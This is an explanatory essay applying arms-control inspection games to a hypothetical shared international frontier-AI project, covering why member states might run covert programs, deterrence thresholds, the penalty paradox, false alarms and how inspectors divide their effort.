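# Inspection games and secret national programs alongside a shared AI project

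## Why might a member of a shared AI project keep a secret program?

A shared AI project is a program that several states fund, govern and benefit from together to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Suppose two rival states set one up, pooling money, chips and researchers. They agree how to divide what the project produces, and each promises to train no frontier model anywhere else. A year later, an official in one government suggests keeping an undeclared data center, with a few hundred researchers who have supposedly left the field. That would be a covert parallel program, a secret national effort to build frontier AI by a state that has joined the shared project and promised not to run one.

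Whether a secret program serves a state's own interests depends on what the state gains by keeping its word, what it gains by cheating undetected, how likely inspectors are to find the program, and what happens if they do. Arms-control theorists study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means faces a party that may gain by secretly breaking a rule. They usually assume that the inspected party is tempted to cheat. That assumption is less secure for AI, because researchers disagree about whether a sensible state would be tempted at all.

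### Who does the building

Proposals for joint control of frontier AI differ mostly in who builds the systems. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call the most centralized version an International Monopoly, in which one international body controls the leading edge and nobody can reach it except through that body. American planners wanted something similar for atomic energy in 1946. In the most decentralized version, states and companies keep building under agreed limits, enforced by the states themselves or by an international inspectorate. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly needs less invasive monitoring. Under agreed limits, inspectors must examine a state's large training runs and judge whether each is permitted. A monopoly removes the need for that judgment, although inspectors may still have to track chips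 to make sure that nobody is building outside it.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, is the most detailed current plan for a true joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that ran the first global satellite network. Countries would buy equity, and receive votes and profits in proportion to it. The United States would hold 52 percent. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15 percent, or a little under 2 percent each if split evenly. China could buy in but would not be a founder. In return, members would need the project's permission to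 train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Forethought published the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The small shares matter for what follows because a member caught cheating can forfeit only the stake it holds.

Two other proposals have narrower memberships. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership in which allies and companies pool money for training clusters that few of them could afford alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" build frontier models together, on the grounds that the United States holds about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as a way to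 exit a moratorium, an idea from Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Plan A, probably the most elaborate recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China, is decentralized. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they put off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) until 2040. Developers make all their AI research public. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders under monitoring, and each superpower keeps the means to destroy the other's computing capacity. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author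 of *AI 2040*, describes the bargain as a trade in which the United States gives up its lead in algorithms and locks in its lead in computing capacity. Within a year or two, the deal grows into a "Consortium" of most major countries.

Plan A does not include a joint laboratory. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticizes the plan for making computing visible to both governments without giving them a procedure for deciding together what to permit. A shared project would need such a procedure. In May 2026, OpenAI endorsed a US-led governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). That body would coordinate safety standards and oversight, which is even further from joint development than Plan A.

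### Three ways to break the promise

A member could also cheat without building a hidden data center, by running unauthorized jobs on project chips in its territory or by taking home trained models and training methods. Or it could leave the project openly and race ahead, betting that its partners will need months to respond.

These call for different defenses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogs 28 ways of checking limits on AI research, lists the tools for finding covert projects separately from those for monitoring declared organizations and declared chips. Forethought's proposal guards mainly against diversion, in particular the possibility that the United States seizes the data centers once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would hold kill switches for those data centers. If the engineering allows it, the project would also encrypt its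 models and divide the pieces among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could reassemble them. These measures would not stop a member from running a secret program on chips that the project never owned.

Open withdrawal poses no detection problem, so the main concern is the head start it gives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) frames the decision as whether leaving first raises the chance of winning the race by enough to outweigh the added chance of catastrophe. An agreement that a state can quit overnight may be steadier than it looks if the other side can restart just as fast, because leaving first then gains little. Plan A tries to reduce the head start directly. According to a summary of the Kokotajlo interview, a breakdown of the deal would trigger the destruction of the computing capacity built since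 the deal began, partly through kill switches controlled by the rival.

A state would probably combine the three, using diverted knowledge in a hidden program that later makes withdrawal attractive. But inspectors have something to find only when the cheating is secret, and they have the least evidence when a hidden program runs on hidden chips.

### What the state would be after

The obvious motive is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead big enough that whoever holds it could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI would get one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would take an abrupt jump in military capability, since rivals can keep pace with gradual gains, and that the jump would have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

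A member of a shared project faces a further obstacle, because its secret program has to overtake the project itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that pooled resources might put an international body so far ahead that even great powers would stop competing. That holds only if the project uses its lead to move fast. Forethought wants a monopoly on AGI largely so that the developer can go slowly at dangerous moments and even stop for months at a time. A secret program could keep working during those pauses, so the more cautiously the partners proceed, the smaller the program that could overtake them.

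Even a state with no ambition to dominate might want a secret program as insurance. Its partner may be cheating, the project may collapse, or one bloc may capture it and shut the others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise this last danger about any monopoly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that a successful global project could itself become powerful relative to any single signatory. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States alone can carry every decision that needs only a simple majority, so a partner with 2 percent of the vote might reasonably want something to fall back on. But from outside, a program kept purely as insurance looks the same as a bid for dominance, so a partner that suspects one has a reason to start its own.

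A member can cooperate sincerely and still keep a secret program. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares the deal he hopes for to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when the two countries' military staffs planned the war together while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project.

A member might also want bargaining power. Forethought includes the threat of a separate program, an "Airbus for AGI", among the ways other democracies might push the United States into sharing control. A member that wanted more votes or a bigger share could make the same threat. This is a slightly odd motive for secrecy, because a state can't bargain with a program nobody else knows about. A state seeking leverage would want its partners to suspect something, or would stay just inside the rules, for example by stockpiling chips it could switch to frontier training at short notice. Inspectors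 should therefore expect ambiguous cases from such members.

### Would a state want to cheat at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a member's motives for keeping a secret program give it a good enough reason to do so. Their arguments use two ideas from game theory. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, taking everything into account. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

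On one view, a state always gains by cheating if nobody sees it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a prisoner's dilemma in order to argue against it. Katzke and Futerman think that two states facing superintelligence are in a trust dilemma instead. Both papers use invented numbers to show how states rank the possible outcomes.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma, from Katzke and Futerman |
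|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives each state 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. In the trust dilemma, a state should still race if its rival races, but it does better by holding back if its rival holds back, because it gets 10 instead of 2. Both racing and both holding back are equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

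Katzke and Futerman base their numbers on the assumptions behind the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that sees it coming has reason to attack before it arrives. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Whoever commanded it at home could override the constitution. A state that believes all this should not race, even if it expects to win. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each side.

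Let q be the chance that the other side is holding back. With the trust-dilemma payoffs, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state does better to hold back if q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one half. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad the states think a race would be, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of AI is not enough to make a state hold back. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system.

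American officials reason this way in public. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, as the Center for American Progress reported. Taken literally, his reason describes a trust dilemma in which the United States doesn't trust China to pause, though many people would hear a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race whatever China did, so China's refusal to pause would not be the reason.

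The trust dilemma fits a shared project less well than a moratorium, for two reasons. First, restraint for Katzke and Futerman means that no state builds superintelligence, whereas the partners in a shared project may be building it already. A member that cheats then adds to a danger it has already accepted in some form. It might add a lot, since a small secret team in a hurry will probably take less care, but the difference is still smaller than that between building superintelligence and not building it. Second, a secret program may exceed the project's ceiling only slightly. If the partners are frightened of AI, they will set a low ceiling, and slightly exceeding it adds only slightly to the danger while still offering some advantage, so fear may lower the ceiling without removing the temptation to exceed it. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a slight overshoot brings only a slight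 advantage, and that their argument concerns decisive advantages.

More recent models derive which game the states are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad the states think a loss of control would be. Both pause if they think it would be bad enough, and both race if they think it would do little harm, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on trust in one region. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Subversion should concern a project with one dominant member and many small ones, because the members furthest behind in AI may well be those with the smallest shares.

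Secrecy can make it more attractive to abandon mutual restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up at its own pace. They think the results may extend to the United States and China. In the model, only racing can last when the risk of disaster is low, either racing or restraint can last when the risk is moderate, and racing is ruled out when the risk is high. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time, a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before the rival reacts, which makes breaking restraint more attractive. A member that runs a secret program alongside the shared project is trying to make that delay as long as possible.

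### Deterrence and reassurance

The purpose of inspection differs between the games, and three payoffs help explain how. Let C be a member's payoff if it complies, T its payoff if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and R its payoff if it cheats and its partners catch it. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the partners find a covert program early enough for a response to matter. Finding it after the secret system has changed the balance of power does not count.

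If the members are in a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than C, so inspection has to deter cheating. Inspection turns a sure gain into a gamble in which a member that cheats gets T if it escapes detection and R if it is caught. The member complies if this gamble looks no better than C, so detection need not be certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same three payoffs, with R set at the value of a race with no agreement, and gives an example in which a 32 percent chance of detection is enough.

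In a trust dilemma, a member that believes its partner is complying already prefers C to T, so it needs grounds for that belief rather than a threat. Katzke and Futerman say that verification in this case works by raising confidence, without changing the payoffs, and so can be far from perfect. The chance of detection, p, still matters, because a clean report from inspectors who would have missed most secret programs is weak evidence that there are none. In Katzke and Futerman's example, inspections would have to lower the American estimate of the chance of a secret Chinese program from 20 percent to below 10 percent before holding back became the safer choice.

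Deterrence and reassurance overlap. Katzke and Futerman also write that neither side has reason to defect because the other would see it and race in turn, which is deterrence. The difference still matters when designing an inspection system. A system strong enough to deter a member that wants to cheat will generally also reassure one that is merely afraid, but a system built only for reassurance fails as soon as one member decides that T is worth more than C.

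## How does an inspection game work?

In a shared AI project, an inspection game has two players. One is a member tempted to cheat because T is larger than C. The other is an inspector, which could be an international agency or the remaining partners acting together. The member knows that the inspector doesn't have the resources to check everything.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from quality control, where inspectors look for faults that occur at random. A state that wants to hide a data center chooses the place and time with the inspectors' habits in mind. Inspectors therefore can't estimate the chance of cheating from past records alone, as an engineer would estimate a failure rate, because that chance depends partly on what the inspectors will do.

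### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, probably published the first inspection game in the open literature. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), an inspector has a fixed number of checks to spread over a longer series of items or events. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a limit on military production, or earth tremors, any of which could be a secret nuclear test. The violator can count the inspector's checks and wait until none are left.

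Dresher's game was zero-sum: whatever one side gained, the other lost. Michael Maschler dropped this assumption in 1966, as von Stengel (2016) recounts in *Recursive Inspection Games*, because a caught violation is worse for both sides than compliance. The violator is penalized, and the inspector learns that it failed to deter the violation. Maschler also let the inspector announce its plan in advance, which greatly changes the outcome of the game.

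*Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour, von Stengel and Zamir, 1996) divides the history of inspection-game research into three phases. Until about 1968, theorists worked mainly on a nuclear test ban. The second phase followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which required the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian plants were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors had to measure the material and compare the result with the plant's books. Because measurements are never exact, theorists had to add statistics to the game theory. In the third phase, after 1985, new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and the apparent failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea, drew attention to the politics of verification.

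Inspection games have been used in practice less than their long history suggests. Avenhaus and Krieger consider nuclear safeguards the most developed application, and say the games deserve more use in verifying other treaties. They found no real application of the smuggling models, although they suspect that some uses are confidential. The theory is probably more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

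*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that arms-control officials complain instead that theorists always suppose a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by deviating.

### How likely must detection be?

Cheating is a gamble between T and R, worth (1 − p)T + pR on average when the detection probability is p. The member does at least as well by complying when

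C ≥ (1 − p)T + pR.

Moving the terms around gives p(T − R) ≥ T − C, so the lowest detection probability that deters is

p* = (T − C)/(T − R).

This is the deterrence threshold. For a member with C = 30, T = 85 and R = −25, it is 55/110, or 0.5. The three values are invented, and each combines several things, such as the member's share of the project's benefits and any penalty for cheating. The member will build a secret program if it thinks the program has a better than even chance of escaping notice, and will not if it thinks the chance is worse than even.

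The required detection rate in the example is one half because the member stands to gain 55 by cheating successfully (85 instead of 30) and to lose 55 if the partners catch it (−25 instead of 30). Only the ratio of these two amounts matters. The partners would need to detect 80 percent of secret programs if the gain were four times the loss, 90 percent if it were nine times the loss, and 20 percent if it were a quarter of the loss. Avenhaus derives the same rule with the payoff from compliance set at zero.

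The formula also covers cases in which inspection is unnecessary or ineffective. If T is no larger than C, as in the trust dilemma, the threshold is zero or below, and the member complies without any threat. If R is at least as large as C, the member loses nothing by being caught. The threshold is then 1 or more, so the member will cheat unless detection is certain, and perhaps even then.

These calculations require numbers that nobody can measure, such as the value a member places on an undetected program. Avenhaus and Krieger call them political parameters, to distinguish them from technical ones such as detection probabilities, and say that inspectors can often estimate them only roughly or not at all. In the example, if the member privately values an undetected program at 140 instead of 85, the threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent.

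### When both sides choose at once

So far p has been given, but somebody has to decide how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. Suppose each inspection costs the inspector e = 1. The inspector loses L = 25 if it misses a secret program, and still loses a = 5 if it catches one, because the partners then have to deal with a broken promise. Every inspection of a cheating member finds the program in time, so the detection probability equals the inspection rate. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

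| | Member complies | Member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, member 30 | Inspector −6, member −25 |
| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, member 30 | Inspector −25, member 85 |

None of the four combinations is stable, because in each one either the inspector or the member would rather switch. If the member complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of a visit. If the inspector doesn't visit, the member would rather cheat. If the member cheats, the inspector would rather inspect, and if the inspector inspects, the member would rather comply.

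The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random with certain probabilities. Each side's probability must leave the other side indifferent between its two options, since a player with a clear preference would act on it and set off the cycle again. The inspector must therefore inspect with probability p*, here one half, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the member. If the member cheats with probability x, the inspector expects to lose 1 + 5x by inspecting and 25x by not inspecting. The member's cheating rate must make these equal, so x = 1/20, or 5 percent. In general, x = e/(L − a).

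The 5 percent more naturally represents the inspector's uncertainty about the member, since a cabinet is unlikely to decide at random whether to build a secret AI program. The inspector can't know, for example, which faction is winning an argument inside the government. On average the member gets 30, the same as if it always complied, and the inspector loses 1.25. In a hundred such cases there would be about five secret programs, and the inspector would miss two or three.

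Avenhaus works through an everyday version, ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection equals the fare, so the inspection rate should be the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly fit this. The same model predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers recognize the inspectors before they can check tickets. A government with a good intelligence service might similarly spot inspections coming.

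Real inspections also fail, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a version of the game in which an inspection catches a violator only some of the time. If inspections in the running example succeeded 80 percent of the time, the inspector would have to inspect 62.5 percent of the time to reach the same threshold, and the member would cheat 6.25 percent of the time. An inspector that would find a hidden data center less than 50 percent of the time it looked could not deter this member even by looking every time. That is a real possibility for AI, where finding a violation may be harder than inspecting often enough.

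### The penalty paradox

Suppose the partners find 5 percent too high and raise the penalty by 20 units, so that R falls from −25 to −45. The member still cheats 5 percent of the time, because its cheating rate, e/(L − a), doesn't depend on its own payoffs. The harsher penalty instead lowers the inspection rate to 55/130, or about 42 percent, because fewer inspections are now enough to keep the member indifferent.

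Nobody is better off, either, since the member still averages 30 and the inspector still loses 1.25. The inspector saves money on visits but loses the same amount from undetected secret programs, because about 58 percent of secret programs now escape detection, up from 50 percent.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about crime and punishment. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a fixed probability, because the weather doesn't respond to umbrellas, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do respond to drivers. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating the second problem like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and gives examples from regulation and international economic sanctions. In his account, changing the size of the penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, but not the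 crime rate. Experimenters have since tested this prediction in the laboratory.

If the paradox holds, partners who want less cheating should change the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the cheating rate to 2.5 percent. Cheating would rise if catching a violator did more harm to the inspecting agency, including to its reputation. If catching one lowered the agency's payoff by 15 instead of 5, perhaps because a scandal would threaten the whole project, the member would cheat 10 percent of the time.

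The paradox also depends on who collects the penalty. In Munich the transport association keeps the fines, and the rate of fare dodging equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces dodging. The same would happen in the shared project if the partners divided the extra 20 units among themselves. Catching a cheat would gain them 15 units instead of losing them 5, and the cheating rate would fall to 2.5 percent. This arrangement would be risky, though, because the partners would also profit from convicting an honest member.

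Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, gave the main reply to Tsebelis. They argue that, even when both sides choose at once, his result holds only if the options are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. Either condition could fail here. A state can choose how large a secret program to build, and a stiffer penalty might lead it to build a smaller one. A big change in payoffs can end the cycle. If T fell below 30, for instance, the member would comply whatever the inspector did.

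Their other objection, that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first, matters more for arms control. Earlier in the dispute, in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the players meet repeatedly and that a one-shot game leaves this out.

### Announcing the plan first

An inspector can move first by announcing an inspection plan and binding itself to carry it out. Theorists call this inspector leadership. The member learns the odds of an inspection but not whether one is coming this time. Maschler imagined having a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds everyone can verify, decide each time whether to inspect.

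If the inspector commits in advance to inspecting 51 percent of the time, a member that cheats gets 0.49 × 85 − 0.51 × 25, or 28.9 on average. It gets 30 by complying, so it complies. The inspector then loses only what it spends on visits, an average of 0.51, instead of 1.25.

Cheating stops mainly because the inspector commits to a rate in advance, rather than because the rate rises from 50 to 51 percent. When both sides choose at once, the member has to cheat occasionally or the inspector would have no reason to inspect. An inspector that has committed to a rate inspects whether or not it expects cheating. At exactly 50 percent the member is indifferent, but von Stengel shows that it still complies in the only equilibrium of this game that holds up at every step. If it cheated at that rate, the inspector would have announced a slightly higher one.

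Leadership also makes penalties useful again. With the extra 20 units of penalty, a binding inspection rate of 43 percent is enough for full compliance, so the partners can either make fewer visits or keep the rate at 51 percent and have some room for error.

The inspector will want a margin above the threshold. At a binding rate of 49 percent, the member cheats every time and the inspector loses about 15.7 on average. At 60 percent, the inspector loses 0.6. Setting the rate slightly too low is therefore far worse than setting it much too high, and the inspector is guessing at the member's payoffs. If T were really 100, the threshold would be 56 percent. A rate of 60 percent would still deter the member, who would cheat every time at 51 percent.

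Avenhaus and Krieger partly address this uncertainty for cases where an agreement fixes the number of inspections and the inspector decides only when to use them. In many of their games, the plan that works best against a state certain to cheat also deters a state that might be persuaded not to cheat, if any plan can. The inspector can then follow that plan without knowing the state's payoffs. This result often fails to hold once false alarms are possible.

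In a zero-sum game like Dresher's, leadership would make no difference, because a player using its best random plan loses nothing by revealing it. Leadership helps here because both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation.

Members may not believe the announcement. If the plan works, every inspection finds an honest member and wastes one unit, so the inspector is always tempted to skip the next one, and a member that expects it to skip will cheat. Von Stengel says the result requires commitment power, since an inspector free to choose would respond to compliance by not inspecting. But Avenhaus and Krieger argue that an inspector can credibly announce its strategy and stick to it, while a state that means to cheat obviously can't. That is a good reason for the inspector to announce its strategy first, if either side does, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect the inspector to keep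 its word.

A fixed budget would give the inspector a reason to carry out its inspections, because an agency that can't keep unspent money has little to gain by skipping them. Avenhaus and Krieger leave the cost of inspections out of the inspector's payoffs because the IAEA works with a budget that governments have agreed in advance. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada write that various international safeguards systems already use the leadership principle, in which the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures beforehand.

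A shared AI project could probably do this for declared data centers. An agency could publish the odds of a visit to each site and let members audit the draws. Committing to a search for undeclared sites is much harder, because it would rely on satellites, informants and intercepted messages, and governments do not publish the odds that these will succeed. The partners can commit to a search budget, but not to a probability of finding anything. The member then has to guess p, and it will cheat if its guess is below the threshold, even if the true figure is well above it.

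### False alarms

Inspectors can err by missing a secret program, which happens with probability 1 − p, or by accusing a member that has complied, which is a false alarm. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, where researchers also have to decide from noisy data whether something is there. Medical and biological researchers usually fix the false alarm rate by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger object to doing the same in safeguards because a false accusation against a state can have serious consequences for both the accused and the accuser.

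False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the value of compliance. If a complying member has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and receives −20 when wrongly accused, compliance is worth 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 20, or 27.5, instead of 30. The detection probability needed to deter a violation rises from 0.50 to 57.5/110, or about 0.52.

The increase is small even though −20 is pessimistic, nearly as bad as the −25 that a guilty member gets. If the partners cleared an innocent member quickly and it ended up with 25, the threshold would barely move, to 0.502. The two error rates are also connected, which is a greater difficulty. With the same evidence, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by demanding stronger grounds for suspicion, and then they miss more real programs.

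To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that inspectors examine a member every year and combine all the evidence into a single suspicion score. Scores vary by chance along a bell curve, and a secret program shifts the curve up by two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The inspectors raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold they choose. The numbers are again invented.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of catching a cheating member | Chance needed to deter |
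|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 52% | 51% |
| 5% | 64% | 52% |
| 10% | 76% | 55% |

An inspector that accepts a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent will just barely deter this member, but a rate of 1 percent is too low. If the evidence were weaker, so that a secret program shifted the scores by only one standard deviation, the inspector would have to accept a false-alarm rate of about 23 percent. It would then accuse an honest member nearly once every four years, and no project could survive that for long. Improving the evidence therefore helps more than making the inspector readier to accuse.

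Avenhaus shows that false alarms can also bring back the cycle between inspector and inspected. In his model, inspections cost nothing. Without false alarms, the inspector has no reason not to inspect, and the state complies as long as detection is likely enough. Once false alarms are possible, inspecting an honest state does some damage, so the inspector is tempted to leave it alone, and the state sometimes cheats. The inspector can again solve the problem by leading. It always inspects, and it announces how much suspicion it will take to raise an alarm. It sets that level so that the false-alarm rate is just high enough for the state to comply, which in the table is slightly below 2.5 percent.

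If the plan works and every member complies, then every alarm is false. The partners can work this out, and they may well hesitate to punish a member they believe is innocent. But if they stop punishing, R rises and the plan no longer deters violations. Avenhaus and Krieger avoid this problem by assuming that inspectors can clear up a false alarm with certainty, though doing so leaves both sides somewhat worse off. A recount might be enough in a nuclear store, but a state would find it much harder to prove that it has no hidden data center anywhere on its territory.

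### Dividing the effort

An inspector with more than one member to watch has to decide where to look. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) study how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time between two parties that might cheat. They find that the best division depends on the detection function, which relates the effort spent on a party to the chance of catching it.

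If the function is concave, meaning that each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before, the inspector should divide its effort between the members according to a fixed plan. Suppose that the inspector would find a member's secret program 70 percent of the time if it spent its whole budget on that member, and 50 percent of the time if it spent half. An even split gives a 50 percent chance of catching either member, which is just enough to deter cheating in the running example. If the inspector instead tossed a coin and spent everything on one member, each would face only a 35 percent chance of being caught (half of 70 percent), and both would cheat.

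If the function is convex, meaning that each additional unit helps more than the last, the inspector should pick one member at random and spend the whole budget there. For example, suppose there are two members, and the inspector is certain to find a secret program by spending the whole budget on one member but has only a 20 percent chance with half the budget. Splitting the budget evenly gives each member a 20 percent risk of being caught, while choosing one by coin toss gives each a 50 percent risk. The members must not learn the result of the toss until they have decided whether to run a secret program.

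Both shapes are plausible for AI. A search for very large data centers might be concave, since a first look at satellite images and electricity use could turn up the obvious candidates, and further work would add less and less. Tracking chips could be convex. An inspector that can account for half of a country's chips has learned little, because a secret program could run on the other half. The inspector may be able to rule out such a program only by accounting for the last few percent.

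The convex case gets worse as membership grows. Forethought's plan has nine founding members. If the inspector can thoroughly examine only one member, chosen at random, each faces a risk of at most 11 percent. To raise that risk to 50 percent for all nine, the inspector would have to examine four or five at a time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues note that later work extends the two-party model to many parties. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, analyze an inspector that has committed to a plan and can check only one of two parties in each period.

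Members will also differ in how tempted they are to cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute within the IAEA over whether a single detection probability could serve as the target for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators who wanted a single target were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A shared project would face the same pressure, because equal inspections look fair and are easier to negotiate. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of inspection effort in advance can waste much of it. If the partners inspected every member equally, they could inspect those with low thresholds more than necessary and still fail to deter the one with the highest.

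## Does sharing knowledge restrain a rival or help it cheat?

Partners in a shared AI project can reward a member with money, services such as the use of the project's models, or research knowledge. Money and services arrive over time, so the partners can cut them off as soon as inspectors find a secret program. The partners can't take back knowledge, because once a member's engineers have learned how to train a better model, they can use what they know in a hidden data center as easily as in a declared one.

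This seems to favor paying members in money and guarding the research. But Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that a leading state can sometimes keep a rival out of a technology race by sharing knowledge, even where a promise of money would fail. The title refers to the nuclear agency's other job, helping states with civilian nuclear technology while they refrain from building weapons. Stafford and Trager marked their July 2022 draft as preliminary, and the paper's page on the Centre for the Governance of AI website lists no journal version.

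### Trading knowledge for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader and a laggard each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists can misuse. Every failure harms both states. An ordinary discovery adds to a state's payoff in every period from then on. A state gets the full value of a discovery if only it has the discovery, and half if both states do, so the leader loses half the value of any discovery it shares.

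The two states are racing to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance between them. Neither knows how far away it is, because each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being that breakthrough. The race ends when one state gets there. In every later period, that state receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

The two states can avoid the race through a bargain. The laggard stops doing research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the laggard stays the same number of steps behind. The leader keeps only the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, the deal ends permanently and each state goes back to pursuing its own interests, which usually means racing.

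Both can gain from this. The leader is certain to win the prize, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, since only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

The leader keeps its side of the bargain because the laggard could start racing again at any time, with the same chance of winning as on the first day. Cash payments don't preserve that threat, because the leader moves further ahead while it pays. The laggard's chance of catching up shrinks, and so does the amount the leader would pay to keep it out of the race. If a laggard far enough behind would give up anyway, the leader can safely stop paying once the gap gets that wide. A laggard that expects this will quit the deal just before then, while it still has some chance of winning. The leader can predict that, so it stops paying earlier, and the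 same reasoning repeats until the agreement fails from the start. Paying everything up front doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Stafford and Trager find some cases in which both kinds of deal work and others in which only cash does. Sharing knowledge works where cash fails if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. When discoveries come quickly, the laggard can predict fairly well when cash payments will end. If discoveries are rare, the leader may keep paying for a long time even when it is one step from stopping, so the laggard has less reason to leave the deal.

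The unraveling also depends on nobody being able to punish the leader. A shared project might change that. For example, the kill switches in Forethought's plan would let a small member put pressure on the United States even if that member couldn't build a rival system.

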